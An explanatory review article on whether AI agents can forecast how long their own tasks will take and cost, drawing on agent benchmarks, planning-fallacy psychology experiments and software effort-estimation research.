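# Can AI agents forecast how long their own tasks will take?

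## What a forecast of one's own task is, and how its error is measured

An AI agent is a language model, together with the program that runs it, that works on a task over many steps by calling tools. Before the agent starts, a user can ask it how long the task will take, what it will cost and whether it will succeed. The answers are forecasts of the agent's own work, and anyone who records them can later compare them with what happened. Psychologists and software engineers have studied people's forecasts of this kind for decades. The research on agents is much newer and often compares them with people.

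### The agent and its runtime

The language model inside an agent only reads and writes text. If a user asks the agent to fix a failing test, the model writes a request to open a file. A program outside the model, called the harness, opens the file and returns its contents, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples of harnesses. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

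*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that researchers share no single definition of "harness", and that some keep the older word "scaffold" for the parts that engineers assemble before a run, such as the instructions and the list of tools. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes a test. To count as a harness, a system must run the loop of requests and results, connect the model to tools, select the text the model receives, and impose controls such as limits and checks.

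A forecast that is accurate for one harness may be wrong for another. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a benchmark of 222 tasks that tests how agents handle time. It compared Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, on the same tasks and with the same requested durations. The Codex runs lasted a median of 1.7 times as long, though they went through a different provider, which may explain part of the gap.

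An agent's runtime is the clock time from when it receives a task to when it stops. An agent that gives up after two minutes has a runtime of two minutes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko keep their timer outside the agent's working environment, so the agent cannot change the record. They start it when the task arrives and stop it when the session ends. They also measure what they call natural runtime, the runtime when nobody has given the agent a time limit or asked it to work for a set period. Forecasts would be hard to judge without this condition because some agents stretch their work to fill the time a user requests.

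A task's natural runtime depends on the model, the harness and how the model is served. It can also differ between two runs of the same setup if the model tries a different repair first. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how long the typical run takes would therefore mispredict many individual runs.

### Four questions that sound alike

"How long will this take you?" asks for a runtime. "What will it cost you?" asks for tokens or money. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers count and bill use by it. Time and tokens are related, and *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) writes down how. The time a model needs for a response is

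φ + o/ρ

where φ is the delay before the first token appears, o is the number of tokens in the response and ρ is the number of tokens the model generates per second. Each tool then adds its own delay, multiplied by the number of calls.

The speed ρ can vary widely for the same model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than standard processing, at up to 750 output tokens per second. Suppose an agent writes 30,000 tokens and spends five minutes waiting for tests to run. The writing takes 40 seconds at 750 tokens per second and 9 minutes and 20 seconds at a fourteenth of that speed. Leaving out the short delays before each response, the total runtime is under six minutes at the faster speed and over fourteen at the slower one.

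An accurate forecast of total tokens can still give a poor forecast of the bill, because different kinds of tokens have different prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $50 per million tokens of output, $10 per million of fresh input, and $1 per million of cached input, which is text the provider has stored from an earlier request. The mix matters because a harness usually resends the whole conversation with every request. In an example from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, an agent audits some code in three requests, and the text sent grows from about 20 tokens to 7,800 and then 13,000.

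An agent's forecast of whether it will succeed should be a probability, given separately from its forecasts of runtime and cost. An agent can correctly predict that it will stop after ten minutes and still hand over code that does not work. *TokenCast* (2026), a method for forecasting token use, counts a task as over when the agent finishes, fails or reaches a limit on the run, so its forecasts cover failures too. It also instructs the forecaster not to treat such a limit as an estimate of the work, since a user who allows an agent two hours has not predicted that it will need them.

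People most often confuse an agent's runtime with the time a person would need for the same task, largely because of a well-known statistic called the "time horizon". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes one for each model it tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages their successful times. It then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half, and the calculation does not use the agent's own runtime.

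METR (2026) put the horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent will take on them. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and it does not publish exact agent times because they vary so much with the provider and the setup.

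Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) discusses METR's figure of nearly five hours alongside the much shorter turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions against comparing the two directly, since many turns end when the agent asks a question or the user interrupts.

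A model's time estimate depends on whose time the question asks about. In an early study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for a skilled human professional than for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times longer. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only around 10%. A test that leaves out the word "you" may therefore not measure a model's forecast of its own time.

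### What the model has to go on

A person can estimate how long a task will take by remembering similar work, but a language model starts with different evidence. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), models learn human task durations from their training text, and a developer can put the current time in the prompt, but models have no access to their own speed or to the time that passes while they generate text. In the paper's example, generating 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's service with network delays, and 20 seconds on a consumer's graphics card, though the prompt can be identical in all three cases.

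Even the customer may not know the speed in advance. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed, but OpenAI may return some requests to standard speed when a customer's traffic rises too quickly. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI promises a more consistent speed than standard processing "even during peak demand", which suggests that server load affects the speed of standard processing. Anthropic sells a similar option in Claude Code, where the user can switch the same model to a faster setting with a short command.

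How long tools take to run is the other large unknown. A project's tests might take two seconds or twenty minutes, and the agent may not be able to tell which from a request to fix one of them. If the agent passes part of the work to a second agent or waits for the user to reply, it must forecast that delay too.

Some of this evidence becomes available once work begins. Agents in Claude Code and Codex can use tools to read the clock, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found time cues in every log they examined, such as test reports with the seconds elapsed and file listings with dates. Two clock readings with some work between them show how fast the agent is working, which a single reading can't. A forecast made halfway through a task can therefore be based on much better information than one made at the start.

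The information a model receives about its tokens depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only two of its older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, automatically receive a running count of the space they have left. For many of the others, a developer can set a task budget, which gives the model a countdown in tokens but not in minutes. Task budgets don't work inside Claude Code. The countdown shows how much of the developer's budget is left, but the task may need far less or far more than that budget. Anthropic advises developers to set the budget by measuring token use on a representative sample of tasks "rather than guessing".

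### Who needs the forecast

In the simplest case, a user planning their day wants to know whether to wait for the agent, go to lunch or leave it running overnight. Programs that delegate work to several agents have a similar but more complicated problem. Garikaparthi describes a manager agent that must choose between a quick method and a slower specialist, and decide which jobs to run in parallel. If the agents below it also delegate work, their timing errors add to its own.

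Different users want different forecasts. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a system that schedules agents' work with carbon emissions in mind, has a model split each task into phases and cautiously estimate how long each will take. The scheduler adds up the estimates, reserves that much time before the deadline and revises the estimate for the remaining work as the task proceeds. These estimates should run high, because leaving half an hour unused does less harm than missing a deadline. A user planning their day would probably prefer a forecast that is too long as often as it is too short.

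Teams with a spending limit need a forecast of what a task will cost. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' use of AI, and *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) gave Uber's cap as $1,500 per employee per month. At the list price of GPT-6 Astra, that would buy 30 million output tokens, with nothing left for input.

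### How to measure the error

Agents' tasks range from seconds to days, so an error in minutes means little without the task's length. A ten-minute error is small for a five-hour task but very large for a two-minute one. Researchers therefore usually divide the forecast time by the actual time. A ratio of 2 means the forecast was double the actual time, and a ratio of 0.5 means it was half.

Bias is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the nth root of the product of all n of them. A bias above 1 means that forecasts are too high overall, and a bias below 1 means that they are too low. A forecast of twice the true value and a forecast of half the true value should cancel out, and they do with the geometric mean, because the geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1. They would not with the ordinary average, which is 1.25.

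A forecaster with no bias can still be wrong every time, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The typical factor measures the size of the errors regardless of direction. For each task, the larger of the forecast and actual times is divided by the smaller, and the typical factor is the geometric mean of these ratios. A typical factor of 1 means every forecast was exactly right, and 3 means forecasts are usually about three times too long or too short.

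The compression exponent describes whether forecasts grow as tasks get longer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit the line

log F = α + β log T + ε

where F is the forecast, T is the natural runtime, α is a constant and ε is the error left over. The exponent is the slope β. If β is 1, a task that takes a hundred times longer gets a forecast a hundred times longer. If β is 0.5, the forecast is only ten times longer, and if β is 0, the fitted forecast does not grow at all.

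Here are two forecasters, A and B, on tasks that really take 5, 15 and 45 minutes.

| | Short task | Medium task | Long task | Bias | Typical factor | Compression exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True runtime (minutes) | 5 | 15 | 45 | | | |
| Forecaster A | 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Forecaster B | 10 | 30 | 90 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A's ratios are 3, 1 and 1/3. They multiply to 1, so A has no bias, even though it is off by a factor of 3 on two of the three tasks. If we ignore direction, A's errors are factors of 3, 1 and 3, so its typical factor is the cube root of 9, or 2.08. B's forecasts are always double the actual time, so its bias and typical factor are both 2. A looks perfect on bias alone, but its typical factor is about the same as B's.

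In practice B is far more useful, because halving its forecasts makes them exact. Multiplying A's forecasts by a constant can't correct them, because they contain no information about which tasks are long. Doubling them raises the typical factor to 2.62, and so does halving them.

The difference between A and B helps show what a model lacks when it makes a forecast. A model that judged the amount of work well but assumed the wrong speed would look much like B, at least on tasks where tools take a small or steady share of the time, and the user could correct its forecasts after timing a few runs. A model that could not tell a small job from a large one would look like A, though its forecasts might still look good by luck. For example, in an early study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Claude Opus 4.8 forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, which was close to its average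 runtime.

The exponent means little without the bias and the typical factor, since B has a perfect exponent but is never right. Variation between runs also lowers the exponent, so the fitted slope will be below 1 even if a forecaster predicts every task's typical runtime exactly.

Forecasts of success need different measures, because the outcome is yes or no. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance will succeed. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the tasks that will succeed from those that will fail. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives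 1.

An agent can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose it completes seven tasks out of ten. If it forecasts a 70% chance of success every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its forecasts don't help a user choose which results to check. If it instead gives 99% to the seven successes and 95% to the three failures, its AUROC is 1 but it is badly calibrated. As with B, a user who has seen enough past results can correct for this by treating 95% as a warning.

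Some forecasts are ranges, such as "between 10 and 40 minutes, with 80% confidence". Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges, and for 80% ranges it should be close to 80%. An agent could reach high coverage by answering "between one second and one year" for every task, so a fair score must also penalise wide ranges. Coverage can also be measured for a single upper limit, which a scheduler with a deadline needs. If an agent gives a time for each run by which it is 90% sure to have stopped, about 90% of runs should stop within their limits.

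## Psychology experiments on how people predict their own time

People often expect to finish their work sooner than they do, even when they know that similar work ran late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report that they published as a paper in 1979.

*Backward planning*, a later paper, defines the planning fallacy as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer in the past. By this definition, someone who has never done a similar task can be far too optimistic without committing the fallacy, and so can a language model with no record of its earlier runs.

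### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky distinguish singular information, which describes the case at hand, from distributional information, which describes how similar cases turned out. For a forecast of a novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, while the sales of other novels are distributional. A forecaster who takes the "internal approach", now usually called the inside view, concentrates on the parts of the present case. The "external approach", or outside view, treats it as one of many similar cases and starts from their results.

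The inside view tends to produce forecasts that are too short because a plan can go wrong in many ways. Late materials, a strike or bad weather can each delay a building, for example. If a project faces ten independent problems that could delay it, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner who considers each problem separately can reasonably expect to avoid it, yet still has a large chance of being late. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding a safety margin rarely helps enough because the planner starts from the original estimate and stays too close to it. Asking how long similar projects usually take avoids this problem because their durations already include delays that nobody would have thought to list.

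Kahneman and Tversky had little direct evidence for this account. They pointed to the habits of scientists and writers, and to Kidd's 1970 study of engineers who forecast repairs at power stations. The best-known experiments came much later.

### What students forecast and what they thought about

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) first studied 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. An interviewer telephoned the students and asked when they would submit it, and the course coordinator recorded when they did. The students forecast 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 29.7% submitted by the date they had forecast. The averages leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later, so the real overrun was larger. Many forecasts missed by no more than five or ten days, but some very late theses raised the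 average.

The interviewer also asked students when they would finish "if everything went as poorly as it possibly could". The average answer was 48.6 days, still a week less than the average actual time, and fewer than half the students finished by the date they gave. But the forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who forecast a later date generally did finish later. As with forecaster B in the earlier example, someone with the students' past results could partly correct their bias.

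In a second study, 104 students named tasks they meant to finish within a week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. On average, they were 74% certain they would finish their academic tasks by the times they forecast, but they finished 37% of them by then. For nonacademic tasks, they were 70% certain and finished 43% on time. This poor calibration suggests that the students believed their forecasts and were not simply stating a hope.

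Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to say every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. One student described a day with a free morning, afternoon classes and then fieldwork, and concluded that the project would probably be done at about seven. Among the 67 students whose recordings were audible, an average of 71% of thoughts were about plans for the project, 7% were about past experience, mostly successes, and only 3% were about possible problems.

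Those percentages fit the inside view, but what people say while forecasting only partly reveals how they forecast. Only 15% of the thoughts were about deadlines, yet the forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the deadlines. Students who finished on time did not mention the past significantly more often than the others, but so few students mentioned it that the comparison is weak evidence.

The fourth study therefore changed what people thought about before forecasting. It gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group made a forecast without any prompting. A second group first described how far ahead of the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to their usual pattern. They also wrote a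 plausible story, based on past experience, of how that could happen.

| Group | Forecast (days) | Actual (days) | Average size of error (days) | Finished by forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled and connected them | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Remembering past assignments had no significant effect on the forecasts. Connecting them to the present task removed the bias, but the typical forecast was no more accurate, because the students now erred about equally in both directions. Similarly, the worst-case forecasts for the theses were less biased than the best guesses but missed by just as many days. A user who wants to avoid late finishes would still prefer the third group's forecasts, but they wouldn't help someone who needs to know which assignments will take longest.

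It is also unclear why the third group's forecasts changed. Only 12.5% of that group mentioned past experience when they listed their thoughts. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that writing a slower story might have been enough to change the forecasts, since no group wrote such a story without also recalling the past.

### Forecasts by outside observers

Kahneman and Tversky expected that people closely involved in a case would overlook the relevance of other cases. If so, a bystander should make a less optimistic forecast than the person doing the work. Buehler and colleagues recruited another 123 students as observers and showed each of them the deadline and forecast of one student from the unprompted group. Some observers also saw the thoughts the student had written down while forecasting, some saw the student's account of past assignments, and some saw both.

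The students doing the work forecast that it would take 5.5 days on average, but it took 6.8. The observers overestimated the time, forecasting an average of 8.5 days. Their average error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the students, but the difference was not statistically significant.

About 73% of observers who saw only the account of past assignments mentioned past experience in their own thoughts, compared with 2% of the students doing the work. But this can explain only a small part of observers' caution, because those who saw only the student's plans still forecast 8.0 days. Instead, 59% of them mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of the students doing the work. They may also have doubted the student's forecast.

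Observers probably do not always forecast too much time. The students in this experiment finished earlier than their accounts of past assignments suggested, but Buehler and colleagues expected observers to forecast too little time for someone who finishes later than usual.

### Three explanations

The student experiments show that people rarely mention past cases when they forecast their own work, and that prompting them to use those cases can remove the bias, but not that neglecting the past causes it. The students' reports of when they usually finished did not correlate significantly with their forecasts, even in the group that had just connected the two. The exercise may only have persuaded that group to add some time.

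A second explanation is that people forecast an early finish because they want one, or because it makes them look good. Buehler and colleagues tested the wish to look good in their second study by telling some students that its purpose was to check the accuracy of their forecasts. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest. Kahneman and Tversky held that the fallacy often appears even when people are penalised for underestimating.

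Motives can still change a forecast. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book on the research in this field, describes several experiments that show this. In one, experimenters offered some participants money for being among the fastest to fold a paper figure. Those participants forecast shorter times than unpaid participants but took about as long. In another, experimenters paid $2 for a forecast within a minute of the actual time and $4 for one within 30 seconds. The paid group forecast longer times than an unpaid group, and its forecasts were less accurate. In a third, participants forecast how long they would watch a bowl fill with tap water, which they couldn't speed up. When motivated to finish fast, people with a strong desire for control gave shorter forecasts. Rewards can therefore strengthen or reverse the optimism, but they can't be its only cause, since it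 also appears without them.

In 2005, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed a third explanation, that people do consult their memories of past tasks but remember the tasks as shorter than they were. They did not present this as the only correct theory, but they argued that the neglect account cannot be complete if the memories people supposedly ignore are wrong.

The two accounts differ on how experience with a task should affect forecasts. If biased memories cause the underestimation, it should be strongest for familiar tasks, because people have few memories of a new one. If neglect of past cases causes it, it should be stronger for new tasks, since Kahneman and Tversky argued that people ignore other cases more when their own seems unique. The evidence is mixed. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which pianists forecast how long it would take to play pieces from their own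 sheet music. Their forecasts were 48% too high for recently learned pieces and 11% too high for well-learned ones, but 19% too low for pieces they knew extremely well. Beginners and advanced players showed the same pattern. A possible reason is that people store a familiar piece as a few large chunks and so recall less of its detail. But with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs, people who had never done it were more optimistic than people with some experience.

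*Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) reports a more direct test, in which people received measured times instead of relying on memory. In three experiments, feedback about actual durations made forecasts more accurate. In one of them, the feedback was the average time that others had taken. The students' recollections in the 1994 experiments had not improved accuracy. This difference favours the memory account, though not decisively, because a person who normally ignores the past would also benefit from seeing a relevant number just before the forecast.

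The 1994 tutorial experiment also provides some evidence against the memory account. The students remembered usually finishing 1.3 days before a deadline, but they finished the tutorial about 2.7 days before the one-week deadline and 4.9 days before the two-week one. If they had relied on their memories, they would have forecast too much time. This does not conclusively refute the memory account, because the students recalled when they had finished, while the account concerns how long the work took.

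### Short tasks, long tasks and regression to the mean

People often forecast too much time for short tasks, although all three explanations assume that they forecast too little. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks of 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the length of tasks under two minutes and underestimate the length of long ones, in both memory and forecasts. The result extends Vierordt's law, a finding from 1868 that people remember short durations as longer than they were and long durations as shorter.

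Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed the research on time forecasts in 2012 and found no general tendency towards optimism or pessimism across all the tasks and projects. Where researchers reported the size of the errors, the average was typically 20–30%.

Whether people treat a task as short depends on what they compare it with. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people watched a circle on a screen for between 494 and 847 milliseconds and reproduced the interval with a key press. They underestimated the longest interval, 847 milliseconds. A week later, when the intervals ranged from 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, they overestimated that same interval, which was now the shortest. Neither optimism nor the difficulty of the task can explain the change, because the interval was the same both times.

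Some of the pattern in project records comes from how researchers sort the tasks. Suppose several equally skilled workers do the same job, and 100 hours is a fair forecast for each of them. Through luck alone, some take 80 hours and others take 120. If a researcher measures the size of a task by the hours it took, all the "large" tasks ran over and all the "small" ones finished early, even though everyone did the same job. This is regression to the mean, in which outcomes that are extreme partly by chance lie further from the average than their forecasts. Sorting by forecast can create the reverse pattern, because some forecasts are high or low by chance. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies and found that all seven that measured size by actual time or cost showed larger tasks being underestimated more, while those that used the forecast or budget showed little or no underestimation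 of larger tasks.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by setting the size of the task themselves. In one experiment, people forecast how long they would take to count stacks of paper, and their forecasts were more optimistic for larger stacks. So part of the effect is real, but optimism may not be its cause.

A forecaster who is unsure about a task should stay fairly close to the average for such tasks. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher forecasting book sales. If the publisher's impressions of manuscripts are unrelated to sales, the best forecast for every book is the average. If the impressions predict sales perfectly, each forecast should match the value the impression suggests. If they predict sales imperfectly, the forecast should fall between the two.

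The same reasoning gives a simple model for time. Let m be the average of log T over many tasks, where T is the true duration, and let x be a forecaster's impression of log T, which is right on average but contains random error. If both log T and the error follow normal distributions, the forecast F with the smallest expected squared error in logs is

log F = m + k(x − m), with k = S/(S + N)

where S is the variance of log T across tasks and N is the variance of the error. On average, log F rises by k when log T rises by 1, so k is the compression exponent defined earlier. If the error varies as much as the tasks do, k is 0.5. When the typical task takes 15 minutes, this forecaster will typically forecast 8.7 minutes for a 5-minute task and 26 minutes for a 45-minute task. The short task gets a forecast 1.7 times too long and the long task gets one 1.7 times too short, yet the bias over the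 whole range is 1. Underestimation of long tasks is therefore weak evidence of optimism unless the short tasks are in the sample too.

Kahneman and Tversky thought that people usually make this adjustment too weakly, and that their forecasts are too extreme for the evidence they have. This is compatible with the pattern by task length, because someone who adjusts only slightly towards the average will still tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

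### From short tasks to long professional work

The student studies and the timed laboratory tasks measure different things. The tutorial in the 1994 experiment took about an hour, but the students forecast a number of days, so most of the forecast concerned when they would get round to it. *The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier et al., 2008), a set of economics slides, defines the fallacy as both underestimating how long a task will take and spreading effort badly, with most of the work done at the end. In Buehler and colleagues' second study, the dates on which students finished academic tasks had a correlation of 0.82 with the deadlines, but their forecasts had a correlation of only 0.23. An AI agent normally starts work when it receives the task, so experiments on minutes of continuous work are the closer comparison for its runtime.

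Those experiments leave out much of what makes real work late. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that laboratory tasks are usually short and contain few surprises, whereas someone assembling furniture at home may find that the screws don't fit. Accurate forecasts in a laboratory are therefore weak evidence of how well people forecast work in which unexpected problems cause most of the delay. The experiments on task length have the same limitation, and nobody knows how much of the overrun in large projects comes from the effect they measured.

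People are also more likely to start real projects that they expect to be quick, whereas everyone in an experiment does the task however long they expect it to take. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of ten painters who bid to paint a house. Even if the painters' time forecasts are right on average, a customer who picks a low bid will tend to get a painter who has underestimated the job. Records of completed work can therefore contain many overruns even when forecasters as a group have no bias.

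The size of an overrun can also depend on which forecast is compared with the outcome. A report on 31 large road projects in Norway found an average cost overrun of 0% against the budgets set when the projects began, but 53% against the earlier estimates that parliament had used to decide whether to build the roads. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen say such a gap may be a sign that planners deliberately gave low estimates to win approval, but they caution that deception is hard to distinguish from errors of judgement, selection and bad luck.

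## Effort estimates in software projects

Software companies usually estimate how much work a project needs before they start it, and many record how much it took. Their records cover months of work, including surprises that laboratory tasks leave out. Companies usually estimate effort, which is the total hours or months that people spend working. A project of ten person-months might occupy one person for ten months or five people for two months, so effort, calendar time and cost can each overrun by a different amount.

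### How large the overruns are

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen) compares ten surveys published between 1984 and 2002. It concludes that 60–80% of projects run over budget or finish late, and that the average overrun is probably 30–40%. The typical cost overrun was 33% or 34% in three surveys. If every project overran by a third, the estimates would have a bias of 0.75. Only 10% of projects finished under budget in one survey and 14% in another.

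Large projects may overrun more often. In a Dutch survey, 55% of projects that used more than 200 person-months overran by more than 10%, while 28% of all projects overran by at least that much. But the survey sorted projects by the effort they consumed, so regression to the mean may explain part of the difference. An American survey found overruns equally common at every size. Development method may matter too. *A Comparison of Software Project Overruns* (Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen, 2005) found smaller effort overruns in projects that developed software in flexible, incremental steps than in projects that followed a fixed sequence.

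InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, reprinted from the magazine *IEEE Software*, reports an average overrun of about 30% and little change in accuracy since the 1980s.

These surveys have serious weaknesses. None used a random sample, and response rates ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Most relied on managers to report and explain their own projects' overruns. In one survey, 51% of respondents blamed cost overruns on over-optimistic estimates and 50% blamed changes to the design or implementation. In another, managers gave the highest rating to users' frequent requests for changes, which managers don't control and so have an incentive to blame. A survey would also count estimates lowered under pressure as optimistic. Moløkken and Jørgensen add that many estimates they had seen were realistic until management found them too high and pressed the estimators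 to lower them.

### The dispute over the CHAOS report

The best-known figure, an average cost overrun of 189%, is much larger. It comes from the CHAOS report, published in 1994 by the Standish Group, a consultancy. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken give reasons to doubt it.

Jørgensen and Moløkken first tried to establish what Standish's 189% figure meant, and found three incompatible descriptions in the company's publications. In the first, the 52.7% of projects that were "challenged", meaning troubled but completed, overran their cost estimates by 189%. In the second, 189% was the average overrun for challenged and cancelled projects together. In the third, challenged projects cost 189% of their estimates, an overrun of only 89%. A project with a budget of $100,000 would end up costing $289,000 under the first description and $189,000 under the third. When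 Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown of overruns, they got about 89%.

Even 89% is far above the 33–34% in comparable surveys. The CHAOS average leaves out successful projects, but these made up only 16% of the total, too few to explain the gap. A more likely cause is how Standish chose its projects, since by its own account it contacted executives "asking them to share failure stories". The questionnaire also seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget, so Standish may have counted these as small overruns.

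Jørgensen and Moløkken could not settle whether the 189% figure was right because Standish refused to describe its method, replying that this would be like giving its business away. They concluded that the figure was doubtful but did not claim to have disproved it. Standish's later figures add to the doubt. The reported overrun fell from 189% to 142% in 1996, 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002, and it is hard to believe that the whole industry halved its overruns in the two years to 1998. According to InfoQ, the 1996 drop also worried Standish, which held back that year's survey while it investigated. Its founder, Jim Johnson, pointed to changes in software development in the mid-1990s as an explanation.

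An inflated figure for the average cost overrun can make bad estimates look acceptable. Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate. A report on the project concluded that this was not so bad, because the industry average was worse.

### Expert judgment and formal models

Most software estimates come from expert judgment. Someone with relevant experience reads the requirements, perhaps splits the work into parts, and names a figure for each. A formal model replaces that last intuitive step with a calculation. Jørgensen (2007), in *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, gives the usual form:

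Effort = a × Size^b × Adjustment factor

Size can be the number of lines of code or a measure of how much the program must do, such as function points. The constants a and b come from past projects, and the adjustment factor allows for the complexity of the work and the team's skills and tools.

The best-known model of this kind is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. In its simplest version, for small teams doing familiar work, a is 2.4, b is 1.05 and there is no adjustment factor. Size is measured in thousands of lines of code and effort in person-months. A program of 10,000 lines should take about 27 person-months and one of 100,000 lines about 302. The longer program takes about 11 times the effort, rather than ten, because b is above 1.

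A model like COCOMO provides an outside view, since its constants summarise how other projects turned out. But nobody knows how many lines a program will have before writing it, so an expert usually has to estimate the size. If that estimate is 30% too low, COCOMO's forecast will be about 31% too low.

Researchers have often compared experts' effort estimates with those of models. In one experiment, five software professionals, COCOMO and a model based on function points estimated the effort of ten finished projects. The professionals were more accurate on average, but they made both the best and the worst estimates. Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* covers fifteen such comparisons. Experts were more accurate in five, models were more accurate in five, and the other five found no difference.

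Whether experts or models gave more accurate estimates seemed to depend on the study's design. Experts were more accurate in all four experiments where the model had not been calibrated, or fitted to the organisation's own projects. In the four experiments with calibrated models, the models did as well as the human estimators or better, but those estimators were students in three experiments and professionals working from information in an unfamiliar format in the fourth. None of the eight experiments therefore compared a calibrated model with well-informed experts.

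Jørgensen's 2007 review covered sixteen studies and found that experts were more accurate on average in ten of them and models in six. This count overstates the experts' lead. The six field studies split evenly, and none found a large difference. Across the twelve studies that reported a common measure, the average error was 99% of the actual effort for experts and 107% for models. Excluding one laboratory study with especially inaccurate estimates, it was 78% for both.

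Differences between individual experts were larger. In the only two studies that allowed the best and worst estimators to be compared, the best expert beat every model and the worst lost to every model. Past results help somewhat to predict which experts will estimate well. Among twenty professionals with similar backgrounds, accuracy on earlier tasks correlated at 0.40 with accuracy on later ones. Using the earlier errors to guess which of two estimators would be more optimistic next time would have been right 68% of the time.

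This near-tie is unusual, because in medicine and psychology simple statistical formulas have matched or beaten expert judgment in most comparisons since the 1950s. Jørgensen suggests that those formulas rely on fairly stable relationships, such as the one between symptoms and a disease, whereas the relationship between a program's size and the effort it needs changes with the technology and the team. Software experts also know things that no model includes, such as that a developer has just finished a similar job. This extra knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because experts also did better in three of the four comparisons where experts and models had the same information.

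Comparisons of estimation models with expert judgment on real projects can mislead because companies choose when to use a model. In one set of field data, model-based estimates looked significantly more accurate. But the estimators had seldom used the model early in a project and had never used it when they lacked experience of similar work, so the hardest cases were left to expert judgment. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the two methods were equally accurate.

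### Overconfidence, inconsistency and anchoring

Software professionals are too sure of their effort estimates. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken studied professionals' estimates of the minimum and maximum effort their projects would take. According to Jørgensen's summary, ranges meant to contain the actual effort 90% of the time did so only 60–70% of the time.

The intervals would have to be much wider to contain the actual effort 90% of the time. If errors follow a normal distribution on a log scale and the intervals are centred correctly, an interval with 65% coverage must become about 1.76 times as wide on that scale to reach 90%. A developer who is "90% sure" that a job will take between 50 and 200 hours should instead say between about 30 and 340. If the estimates are also too low on average, the upper limit must be even higher.

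Experience does not seem to fix this. Researchers interviewed 54 software maintainers, each before and after a maintenance task. A simple regression model predicted unexpected problems better than maintainers with long experience did.

Developers also give different estimates for the same task at different times, whereas a formal model always gives the same answer for the same inputs. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (2007), Grimstad and Jørgensen had seven experienced professionals estimate sixty tasks over three months. Six of the tasks appeared twice. Each person's two estimates of the same task differed by 71% on average, and the correlation between them was 0.7.

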